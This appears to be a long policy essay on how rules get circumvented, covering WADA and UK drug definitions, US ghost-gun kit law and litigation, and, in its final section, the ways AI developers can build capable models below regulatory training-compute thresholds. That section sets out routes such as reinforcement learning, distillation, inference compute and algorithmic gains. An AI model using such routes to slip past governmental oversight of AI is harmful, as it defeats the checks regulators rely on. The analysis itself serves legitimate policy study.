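The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a list of substances that athletes may not use. Several categories on the list name examples and then add other substances with "a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". Either similarity is enough, so a new drug with a different structure is still banned if its effect is similar. The American analogue law, as most courts read it, requires both a similar structure and either a similar effect or a claim of one. WADA's list also prohibits any drug that its other sections do not cover and that no health authority has approved for treating people.

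Such wide wording would be harsh in criminal law, particularly because athletes can break the rules without intending to. It is easier to defend in sport, where the usual penalty is a ban from competition. Athletes can also ask their anti-doping organisation about a product before using it, or apply for permission to take a drug they medically need. Even so, WADA has to make exceptions. Caffeine is a stimulant and can improve performance, but WADA only monitors its use and does not prohibit it.

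### Does an effect-based ban cover too much?

Critics of effect-based bans object that almost anything can affect the mind. Barrister Blogger thought the British definition probably covered flowers, incense and air freshener, but accepted that nobody would be prosecuted for selling flowers. UK Police Law Blog also describes the definition as very wide, with a similarly wide list of exceptions. Critics worry that what people may do then depends on what Parliament remembered to exempt and what prosecutors choose to ignore. Schauer raises the same concern about telling a police officer to "ensure safe driving" instead of enforcing a speed limit.

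Defenders of the Act can answer that the definition is only part of the offence. A florist does not expect customers to take roses as a drug, so selling them is not a crime. The answer is less convincing for incense, because some people burn it to change their mood and the seller may know this. Still, the 2018 review found no known case of the Act harming trade in exempt products, and the government had not needed to change the exemptions. This reassurance does not extend to new products, since a company that abandons an idea because of the Act is unlikely to appear in any statistics.

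A harder problem is that the definition does not mention harm. If a company invented a recreational drug much safer than alcohol, selling it would be a crime, even though selling alcohol is legal. The Act blocks substitutes that are less harmful than the original (r below 1 in the net-harm formula) as well as more harmful ones. Defenders can reasonably say that nobody knows r for an untested compound, so the seller should have to wait for evidence.

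That argument is stronger if there is a workable way to get permission. New Zealand's 2013 law lets a manufacturer apply for approval by showing that a product is low-risk. The British Act lets ministers add exemptions after consulting the ACMD, if both Houses of Parliament approve, but gives manufacturers no procedure for requesting one. The ACMD's advice on poppers took nearly four years, even though the Home Secretary who asked for it was already in favour.

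## Gun kits, unfinished parts and printed weapons

The drug laws described so far mostly deal with finished products, but a gun can reach its buyer as a box of parts that won't fire until the buyer does some more work. If the law covered only working guns, a seller could avoid it by leaving the last half-hour of work to the customer. Since 1968, American law has therefore covered some things that people can "readily" convert into guns, and courts have had to decide how much work can remain before the law no longer applies.

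### The part that counts as the gun

The Gun Control Act of 1968 is the main federal law on the American gun trade. Congress passed it shortly after the assassinations of Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King, having found that criminals could too easily buy untraceable guns, often by mail. Anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms needs a federal licence. Manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on each firearm, and dealers must record their sales and usually check a buyer's background before handing over a gun.

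Background checks are meant to keep guns from people the law bars from having them, such as convicted felons. Serial numbers and sales records help police trace a gun found at a crime scene to the person who bought it.

These duties apply only to a "firearm". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Act defines a firearm as any weapon that will fire a projectile with an explosive, or is "designed to or may readily be converted to" do so. The definition also covers the weapon's "frame or receiver", even when sold separately. The frame or receiver is the main structural part, which houses the firing mechanism. Gunmakers usually call it a frame on a handgun and a receiver on a rifle.

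Owners can replace a gun's barrel, trigger or stock, so federal law identifies a gun by a single part, the frame or receiver. A 1938 statute had treated "any part or parts" of a gun as a firearm, but Congress narrowed this in 1968. The frame or receiver carries the serial number, and buying one from a dealer requires the same background check as buying a complete pistol. These federal requirements do not apply to a barrel, trigger or magazine sold separately. Whether they apply to an unfinished piece of metal or plastic therefore depends largely on whether it has become a frame or receiver.

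### Leaving the last step to the buyer

People who make a gun for their own use do not have to mark it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains. This exemption mattered little in 1968 because few individuals could afford the machinery. Reinforced plastics and cheaper tools later made home assembly practical. Companies began to sell unfinished frames and receivers, sometimes called "80%" receivers, alone or in kits with the other parts.

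The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, had not considered some of these parts complete enough to be firearms. Some sellers said their kits weren't firearms either, and sold them without a licence, a serial number, a background check or a sales record. Guns without serial numbers became known as "ghost guns" because the police can rarely trace them.

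Most American adults could legally own a gun built from a kit, just as they could own one from a shop, so the kits circumvented the rules on marking and recording guns rather than a ban on owning them. A person barred from having guns broke the law by owning either kind, but buying a kit avoided the background check that would have stopped the purchase. In Katyal's price model, such a buyer lost very little by switching to a kit, perhaps half an hour of work. Hobbyists who enjoy building guns might have chosen a kit even without the Act, so not every sale was a substitution.

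### The ATF's 2022 rule

In April 2022 the ATF issued a rule that extended its definition of a firearm to kits that someone could readily complete, assemble or convert into a working gun, and to partly complete frames or receivers that someone could readily finish. Companies selling either would need a licence and have to follow the rules on serial numbers, records and background checks.

The ATF defined "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way. It listed eight factors to consider: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of missing parts, expense, the scope of the work and feasibility. The rule excludes raw material, such as liquid plastic or an unformed block of metal, because nobody could clearly identify it as an unfinished gun part.

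Under the rule, the ATF may also consider instructions, tools, marketing materials or jigs (templates that guide a tool) that the seller supplies. Companies could no longer rely on old decisions that their unfinished products were not firearms. Hobbyists still did not have to mark guns they made for themselves, but a dealer who acquired a homemade gun had to mark it within seven days or before passing it on, whichever came first.

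### The kit that took 21 minutes

Gun manufacturers, hobbyists and others challenged the rule before it took effect. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, ruled against the ATF, and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed. It read the Act as excluding all kits, even complete ones, and all unfinished frames, even those close to completion. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two.

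Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion focuses on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the components of a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

To be a firearm, the kit had to be a "weapon" that people could readily convert into something that fires. On the first point, Gorsuch reasoned that the names of manufactured things usually refer to a function, and that people often apply them to unfinished objects whose function is obvious. For example, someone who has just bought a table from IKEA may call it a table while it is still in pieces. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon, and Gorsuch thought the purpose of a kit called "Buy Build Shoot" was equally clear.

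On the second point, Gorsuch compared the kit with a starter gun, which the Act names as a weapon. A starter gun normally fires blanks at sporting events, and its barrel is blocked. Since it can't fire bullets and isn't designed to, Congress must have included it because people can readily convert it to do so. An earlier court had found that a person with no special knowledge could do this in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware shop. Polymer80's kit took no more time, skill or equipment to turn into a working gun, so it also counted as readily convertible.

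Unfinished frames needed a separate argument because the Act's words about ready conversion don't appear in its provision on frames and receivers. Gorsuch considered a Polymer80 frame that a novice could finish within minutes, and reasoned that "frame", like "table", can refer to an unfinished object. He also noted that the ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and that the challengers said they did not object to this earlier practice.

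The ruling left most of the difficult cases open. The challengers had brought a facial challenge, which the Court took to mean they had to show that the rule itself conflicted with the Act, not just its application to some products. A single kit that the Act clearly covered was therefore enough to defeat their claim. The Court did not say at what point a kit becomes too incomplete to be a weapon, a problem Gorsuch compared to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap.

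Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but thought that a business acting in good faith might struggle to tell which kits were firearms. He was somewhat reassured that violations of the licensing, record-keeping and marking rules must be wilful, meaning that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks, however, prosecutors need only prove that the seller knew the relevant facts, much as in one of the two ways to prove knowledge in *McFadden*. Justice Sotomayor was less worried, because manufacturers can ask the ATF to classify a product before they sell it.

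### Thomas and Alito

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that to convert a thing is to change it into something else, so an object that needs conversion isn't a frame yet. Congress had included "readily be converted" in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames, presumably on purpose. The ATF itself had made this argument in a court filing in January 2021. Thomas also thought starter guns were a poor comparison, because they usually have working frames and the kits do not.

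Thomas's argument is stronger for frames than for kits. The Act's clause on frames doesn't mention conversion, so the majority had to explain why it covers unfinished ones, and it relied partly on the challengers' concessions. But the clause on weapons explicitly includes things that do not yet fire, and it would be odd if it covered a starter gun with a blocked barrel but not a kit containing all the parts of a pistol.

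A separate law covers the frame or receiver of a machine gun. He also warned that if a part already counts as anything people can readily convert it into, the receiver of an AR-15, a popular semi-automatic rifle, might count as a machine gun receiver, and millions of owners could be criminals. The majority replied that the two statutes use different language and that the government had rejected that reading.

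Justice Alito dissented separately on procedural grounds. He agreed that the Act covered the two Polymer80 products, so eight of the nine justices accepted that a kit as complete as "Buy Build Shoot" is a firearm. He objected that the parties had barely argued whether such a demanding test should apply to a challenge to a regulation. An agency could defend almost any regulation if one lawful application were enough.

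### How much work is too much?

The following table arranges the main examples from the case roughly by how much work they need.

| Object | Work needed before it functions | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled rifle | Reassembly, with no parts missing | A firearm, as both sides agreed |
| Polymer80's unfinished frame | Minutes, with common tools and little skill | The Act covers it |
| "Buy Build Shoot" kit | 21 minutes in a test, with common tools | The Act covers it |
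| Starter gun | Less than an hour, with a power tool | The Act names it |
| Kit that lacks essential parts | Much time, expertise and uncommon equipment | The Court left this open |
| Block of metal or liquid plastic | The entire manufacture | The rule excludes it |

A product that needs no more work than a starter gun is readily convertible, but one that needs two hours of work may be too. The ATF's rule also doesn't fix how much weight to give time, tools, skill and missing parts, which can conflict. One kit might take ten minutes on a machine that few people own, and another might take a whole weekend with a screwdriver.

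A fixed limit would be clearer but easier to exploit. If the law covered any kit that takes less than an hour to finish, sellers would have a reason to make kits that take slightly longer, just as a dealer might add a trace of solvent to GBL to get under a 99% limit. Officials would also have to decide whose working time to measure, since an experienced gunsmith works faster than a beginner.

If the test covered only complete kits, a seller could also avoid it by leaving out one cheap component for the customer to buy elsewhere, which is presumably why the ATF considers how easily people can get the missing parts. Jigs are harder to regulate because the rule refers to jigs that the seller supplies, so one company could sell the bare receiver and another could sell the jig. Thomas reproduced ATF photographs of two unfinished receivers, one alone and one with a jig and drill bits, and objected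 that the ATF regarded only the second as a firearm. The distinction makes sense if the test is ease of conversion, since a jig reduces the skill required.

The test also covers more objects as tools become cheaper and easier to use, because people can then readily convert objects that once needed a workshop. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but a manufacturer's product could legally become a firearm without any change to its design. A similar problem arises with AI models that other people can modify.

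### The ruling in Texas

After the Supreme Court's decision, the case returned to O'Connor. The remaining challengers were Defense Distributed, a company that makes some of the affected products, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. They turned to constitutional arguments that the justices had not considered. In *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026), the foundation objected that the rule covered parts that would become guns only after enough further manufacturing.

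On 17 August 2026 O'Connor held that the two disputed provisions were unconstitutional. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that he found they violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, because the rule restricted access to components people need to make or repair their own guns. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder as precedents. Josh C, in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, explains that O'Connor rejected these precedents because the laws mainly aimed to prevent accidents, not to make homemade guns traceable.

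O'Connor also found the rule too vague, the same objection Babcock had accepted in *Forbes*. The ATF's eight factors are not a complete list and have no fixed weights, so in his view applying them amounted to "guesswork and intuition". That fairly describes the difficult cases, but not a complete kit that a beginner can assemble in 21 minutes. The criticism also seems to apply to the 1968 Act, which itself uses the word "readily". Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, sees possible consequences for other gun laws.

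The ruling's immediate effect is small. O'Connor barred the government from enforcing the provisions, but his ruling protects only Defense Distributed and the foundation's members, and covers only four of the company's products. A competitor selling a nearly identical kit would still need a licence and a serial number under the rule. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called the result "narrow but important". Everytown Law, which supports gun control, expected the Justice Department to appeal.

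### Bump stocks and the trigger

The ATF lost a similar case, *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the year before its victory in *VanDerStok*. The case concerned bump stocks, attachments that use a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to push the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger, so that the rifle can fire at a rate similar to a machine gun's. The ATF had banned the devices by classifying them as machine guns after a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017.

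Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". With a bump stock, the trigger still moves once for each shot, although very quickly. The Supreme Court therefore held that bump stocks were outside the definition and struck down the ban.

The two cases came out differently mainly because of how the statutes were worded. Congress defined a firearm partly by what people can turn it into, which let the ATF include a new kind of product. It defined a machine gun by how the trigger works, so a device that achieved much the same result in another way was not covered. A definition based on rate of fire might have covered bump stocks, but manufacturers could then have designed devices to fire just below the limit, and some very fast shooters might have exceeded it with ordinary rifles.

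The Congressional Research Service observes that Congress can change either result by amending the law. Naming bump stocks in the definition would probably end the dispute about that device, but not disputes about later devices.

### What the tracing figures show

Law enforcement agencies sent the federal government about 1,600 ghost guns for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report that cites the Justice Department. The number was higher the year after the ATF issued its 2022 rule than the year before.

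The figure grew by about 86% a year between 2017 and 2021, and by about 20% a year over the next two years. But the annual increase in the number of guns hardly changed, at about 4,350 in the first period and 4,250 in the second, and percentage growth commonly slows as a small base gets larger. These figures therefore show no clear effect of the rule, but they don't exclude one.

Part of the reason is that the rule affects new sales, while the police may recover a gun years after someone built it. A gun built from a kit sold in 2020 could easily appear in the 2023 figures, and without a serial number or a sales record, investigators have little way of dating it. Legal uncertainty may also have weakened the rule in its first years, since O'Connor had ruled against it by mid-2023.

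The figures count only the ghost guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing. They leave out guns that police never find, such as those hobbyists keep at home, and guns that police find but do not submit. The government has described attempts to trace these weapons as "almost entirely futile", so some police forces may once have seen little point in submitting them. If those forces began to do so as ghost guns became better known, the true increase was smaller than the reported one.

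It is also unclear how much extra crime the kits made possible. Some people who used a ghost gun could have passed a background check and bought an ordinary pistol, in which case the main harm was that police lost the chance to trace the gun. Others could have bought a stolen gun. The kits did the most harm when buyers would have failed a check and had no other easy source, but a count of recovered guns can't show how often this happened.

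### Printing and milling at home

The ATF's rule regulates companies that sell nearly finished gun parts. Someone who prints a frame from plastic or mills one from a block of metal does not need such a company. The rule does not cover the plastic or metal because it is too far from being a gun, and the exemption for homemade guns still applies. A successful rule on kits could therefore push some buyers towards printing, although the Justice Department's figures do not separate printed guns from other homemade ones.

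3D printers have also become much cheaper, and some now cost several hundred dollars. Lieb cites an industry estimate that the number worldwide rose from 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million. Nearly all of them make harmless things, such as toys and machine parts, so banning the printers would be highly disproportionate.

About a third of American states have banned or regulated homemade guns without serial numbers. A rule against possessing any unmarked gun is hard to design around, because it applies whether the owner bought a kit, milled the frame or printed it. But it is difficult to enforce, because there is no dealer to refuse the sale and police may not find the gun until someone has used it. Some states have therefore tried to act earlier, by controlling the digital files or the printers.

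Defense Distributed has fought New Jersey for eight years over the state's restrictions on distributing files for printing guns. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company. The judges accepted that constitutional free speech protection can cover computer code, but held that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). The company petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). Its lawyers also ask the justices to resolve a disagreement between appeals courts about where the case belongs (Blackman and Flores, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

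Even if such laws survive, they are likely to have limited effect on files that people have already copied. A company with a known address can stop publishing, but it can't recall every copy, and people in other countries can publish their own.

New York was the first state to pass a law that could require new 3D printers to include technology that blocks the printing of guns. California followed with AB 2047, which passed in final votes of 30 to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 18 in the Assembly (Stevenson, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, 2026). The governor's office announced in September that he had signed it. In *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that printed guns have no serial number or paper trail, and that the law will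 stop them "at the source".

The main technical objection is that software can't reliably recognise a gun part by its shape. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that gun parts often have the same geometry as ordinary parts, and gives the example of a hand drill model that somewhat resembles a gun. If the software blocks the drill, it obstructs people with harmless projects. If it allows the drill, gun designers learn what shape to imitate. These are Schauer's errors of over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but here software makes them and nobody with discretion reviews the result.

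Manufacturers would also face a legal difficulty, because their software would have to distinguish gun parts from other objects, and the courts have not settled where that line falls (Schwaar, 2026, *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*). O'Connor's ruling does not affect the New York law directly, but challengers could draw on it to argue that the Second Amendment protects making a gun at home, or that the law is too vague about what the software must block. Critics also worry about privacy.

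California's legislature postponed the technical problem by amending the bill to add a waiting period that ends on 1 July 2027. The main requirement also can't begin until ASTM, a technical standards organisation, has acted. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that existing printers are exempt. Anyone who already owns a printer, or can buy an old one, can therefore avoid the blocking software for as long as the machine lasts.

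## How an AI model can be highly capable and still fall below a compute threshold

Officials can judge how close a gun kit is to a gun by timing someone who assembles it. An AI model is harder to judge, because it is a file of numbers whose abilities appear only when someone runs it. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as a proxy for capability, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and laws in California and New York set one of 10^26. These thresholds are useful only if models below them are generally less capable than models above them.

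### Why regulators chose training compute

A developer trains a model by running a lot of data through it and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for this work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

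Supporters of compute thresholds argue mainly that training compute tracks capability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text, and that the errors shrink in a fairly regular way described by formulas called scaling laws. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at practical tasks.

Training compute also has administrative advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or designs. Cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold exempts most small companies and universities.

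Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk. It correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and each link is imperfect. They therefore want regulators to use a threshold only as an initial filter. Developers above the threshold would have to notify the government and test their models, and the results would help decide which safety measures they needed. This protects harmless large models from needless restrictions, but a dangerous model below the threshold would not trigger the tests.

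### The expected cost of staying below the line

Heim and Koessler also argued that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. A benchmark score would be easier to manipulate, because a developer might lower it without making the model much less useful.

If this is right, compute thresholds avoid much of the trouble that drug schedules have had. The seller who replaced a banned cannabinoid with HHC gave up little, but a developer who shrank a model to escape regulation would lose some of the model's value. The smaller model would also be less dangerous, so leaving it unregulated would do less harm.

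The argument holds when methods are fixed, as Heim and Koessler specified. They knew that better algorithms would let developers do more with less compute, but they regarded this as natural progress and expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Developers can change their methods as well as the amount of compute they use, and they have good commercial reasons to do so.

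### Training after pretraining

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of selected examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for successful answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and in the cases they knew of it never took more than about 14%, except for one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates from 2023 that improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

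Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, tried to work out when fine-tuning amounts to training a new model. They used a scaling law in which prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from chance was a 2% fall in error, which requires compute to rise by a factor of

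0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. They proposed that regulators count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning would stay exempt, which matters because developers had already published more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

A 15% rule is sensible if the extra training resembles pretraining. It works less well for reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's problem-solving much more for the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a "reasoning" model that was probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard competition mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question. Epoch AI thinks the additional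 training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. By the scaling law above, 10% more pretraining would have cut prediction error by only about 1.4%.

R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, allows a cleaner comparison because the scores come from the same model at different points in its training. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. The argument that later training uses too little compute to count is therefore weaker than it was.

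Adding up the compute from every stage of training, as the EU does, only partly solves the problem. The total gives an operation of reinforcement learning the same weight as an operation of pretraining, even when the reinforcement learning adds much more to the model's abilities.

### Distillation and model expansion

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to many possible next words, which contain more information than the single word that appears in ordinary text. Producing a good student may require a teacher that took a lot of compute to train, but a threshold that counts only the student's training leaves that compute out.

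Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten. The results behind this estimate vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute. Another distilled model, MiniMA, needed 50 times less compute than the model it was distilled from. Reinforcement learning agents that learned from earlier agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match them, but only two to five times less to surpass them.

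Much of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the compute, but it dates from 2019 and could not hold a conversation. Pistillo and Villalobos also infer part of the compute saving from the student's smaller size. A model a tenth as large needs about a tenth of the compute if it trains on the same amount of data, but developers often train small models on more data.

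Distillation has since become common among leading developers. Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI. But that doesn't mean distillation cuts compute tenfold, and evidence from older models can't settle how much it saves at this scale.

How much distillation weakens a compute threshold depends on the teacher model. If the teacher is above the threshold, regulators may already have its test results, although the student model could lack some of the teacher's safety training. If the developer never releases such a teacher, regulators will know about it only if the law covers internal models and someone checks. If the teacher is below the threshold, distillation mostly produces a cheaper copy of a model the law already allowed.

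Language models can also write training text for other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating such text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it considers an extreme case. GPT-4o wrote the text, so phi-4 also benefited from the much larger computation used to train GPT-4o.

Model expansion is the reverse of distillation. The developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the larger model doesn't have to learn everything again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. A model that would otherwise need 10^26 operations would then need between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold but above the European one.

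### Using more compute when the model runs

A model can also perform better by doing more work on each task, such as reasoning at greater length, checking its answer or making several attempts. This uses more inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the threshold rules it surveys attach no obligations to inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. On this estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using one trained with 10^24. For mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. These estimates predate most of the reasoning models now in use, which developers train to benefit from longer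 computation.

In a more recent study, *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran leading models on the same tasks with different limits on the number of tokens they could use. In cybersecurity, it estimated the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to 14 hours for the best models.

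Twenty times more computation therefore let the models handle tasks seven times as long. AISI had earlier estimated that the length doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so the extra computation helped about as much as roughly a year of new models. We can't infer from this how much training it could replace, because newer models differ in more than their training compute. AISI also found that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so estimates based on older models may be too low.

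How much extra computation helps depends on the task. In AISI's tests, a tenfold increase in tokens raised performance on software engineering by about 25%, while on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra computation helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running its code. This makes thresholds less useful for limiting cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

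Training a model takes compute once, but inference takes compute every time someone uses it. Suppose a task takes 10^15 operations on a model trained with 10^26, and 10^18 on a model trained with 10^24. These figures are invented, but they fit the estimate of 1,000 times more inference for 100 times less training. The smaller model saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training and uses about 10^18 more per task, so it uses less compute overall until it has done about 100 million tasks.

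A popular chatbot could pass that number quickly, so a large shift from training to inference is unattractive for a mass-market product. Someone who wants to carry out a few dozen cyberattacks would stay far below that number. The cost of inference therefore discourages ordinary companies from this route much more than it discourages the people a safety law is mainly meant to stop.

Counting inference compute toward the existing threshold would not help much. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 50-million-token task takes about 10^19 operations, or one ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold.

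### Combining models and adding tools

Repeated attempts are useful even if the model itself doesn't improve. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misinterprets a problem once will often do so again. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

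Using several different models reduces the first difficulty, and one model can check another's work. A threshold that applies to each model separately doesn't cover the combination. Five models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each used 2.5 × 10^26 in total, although each is at only half the American threshold. Together they can't necessarily do what one model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations can do, because working together doesn't supply knowledge that all five lack.

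Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, store notes and correct its mistakes. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's general-purpose model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other tools. OpenAI's o3 also did significantly better on tests with tools than without them. Scaffolding adds nothing to training compute, and people other than the developer can build it after the model's release, so the developer can't account for all of it when reporting to a regulator.

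### Better algorithms and architectures

The other routes mostly change where the computation takes place. Algorithmic progress reduces how much a developer needs in the first place. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the amount it will take in t years is

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t.

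Published estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to sixtyfold (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

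If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, a model that only just crosses the American line today could have an equally capable successor below the European line in 15 months. Matching a model trained with 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler price at $70 million, would cost about $12 million after one year and $2 million after two, even if chips became no cheaper. Frontier developers would benefit too, since in two years a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would achieve as much as one of 3.2 × 10^27 does today.

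New architectures, or new ways of arranging a model's parameters, account for some of this progress. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, only some of the parameters process each token, so the model can be very large without a matching increase in computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses this design as an example of how many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, the design might make a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient.

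The formula above ignores this difference in scale. If an improvement cuts the compute needed by a factor of six at 10^26 but by less at 10^25, each further reduction becomes harder, and the figures for the second year are probably too low. A threshold will still become outdated, but a model that needs a data centre today may take longer to reach a home computer than the formula predicts.

The published reductions in training compute also overlap, so they should not all be multiplied together. Multiplying 10 from distillation, 100 from inference and 6 from a year of better algorithms gives 6,000, which would count some of the reduction twice. A yearly estimate based on how capable new models are for their training compute probably already includes some of the benefit of distillation.

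Barnett distinguishes two problems that follow from greater efficiency. A regulator can respond to more capable models in known data centres by lowering the threshold, although this would cover more developers. A regulator would find it harder to deal with training that needs so few chips that nobody is monitoring them. Barnett thinks regulating compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

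### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate how much compute the leading developers used, because the companies kept their figures secret. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and many used considerably fewer operations.

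Anthropic said better algorithms were the main reason. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data. A company can therefore use an enormous amount of compute in total even if each model it releases falls below the threshold.

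backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to Anthropic's clarification that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not get below 10^26 operations by leaving out later training. But a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" models in the disclosure need not include the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks they took much less. If well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator can't rely on public estimates to find models near the threshold.

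This is the strongest evidence so far against Heim and Koessler's expectation. They were right that a developer using the methods of 2024 would have got a weaker model from less compute. Two years later, a leading company could improve on the best models available while staying below the American threshold of 10^26. That threshold may still identify the very largest training runs, but it no longer covers all the models that advance the frontier.

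### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

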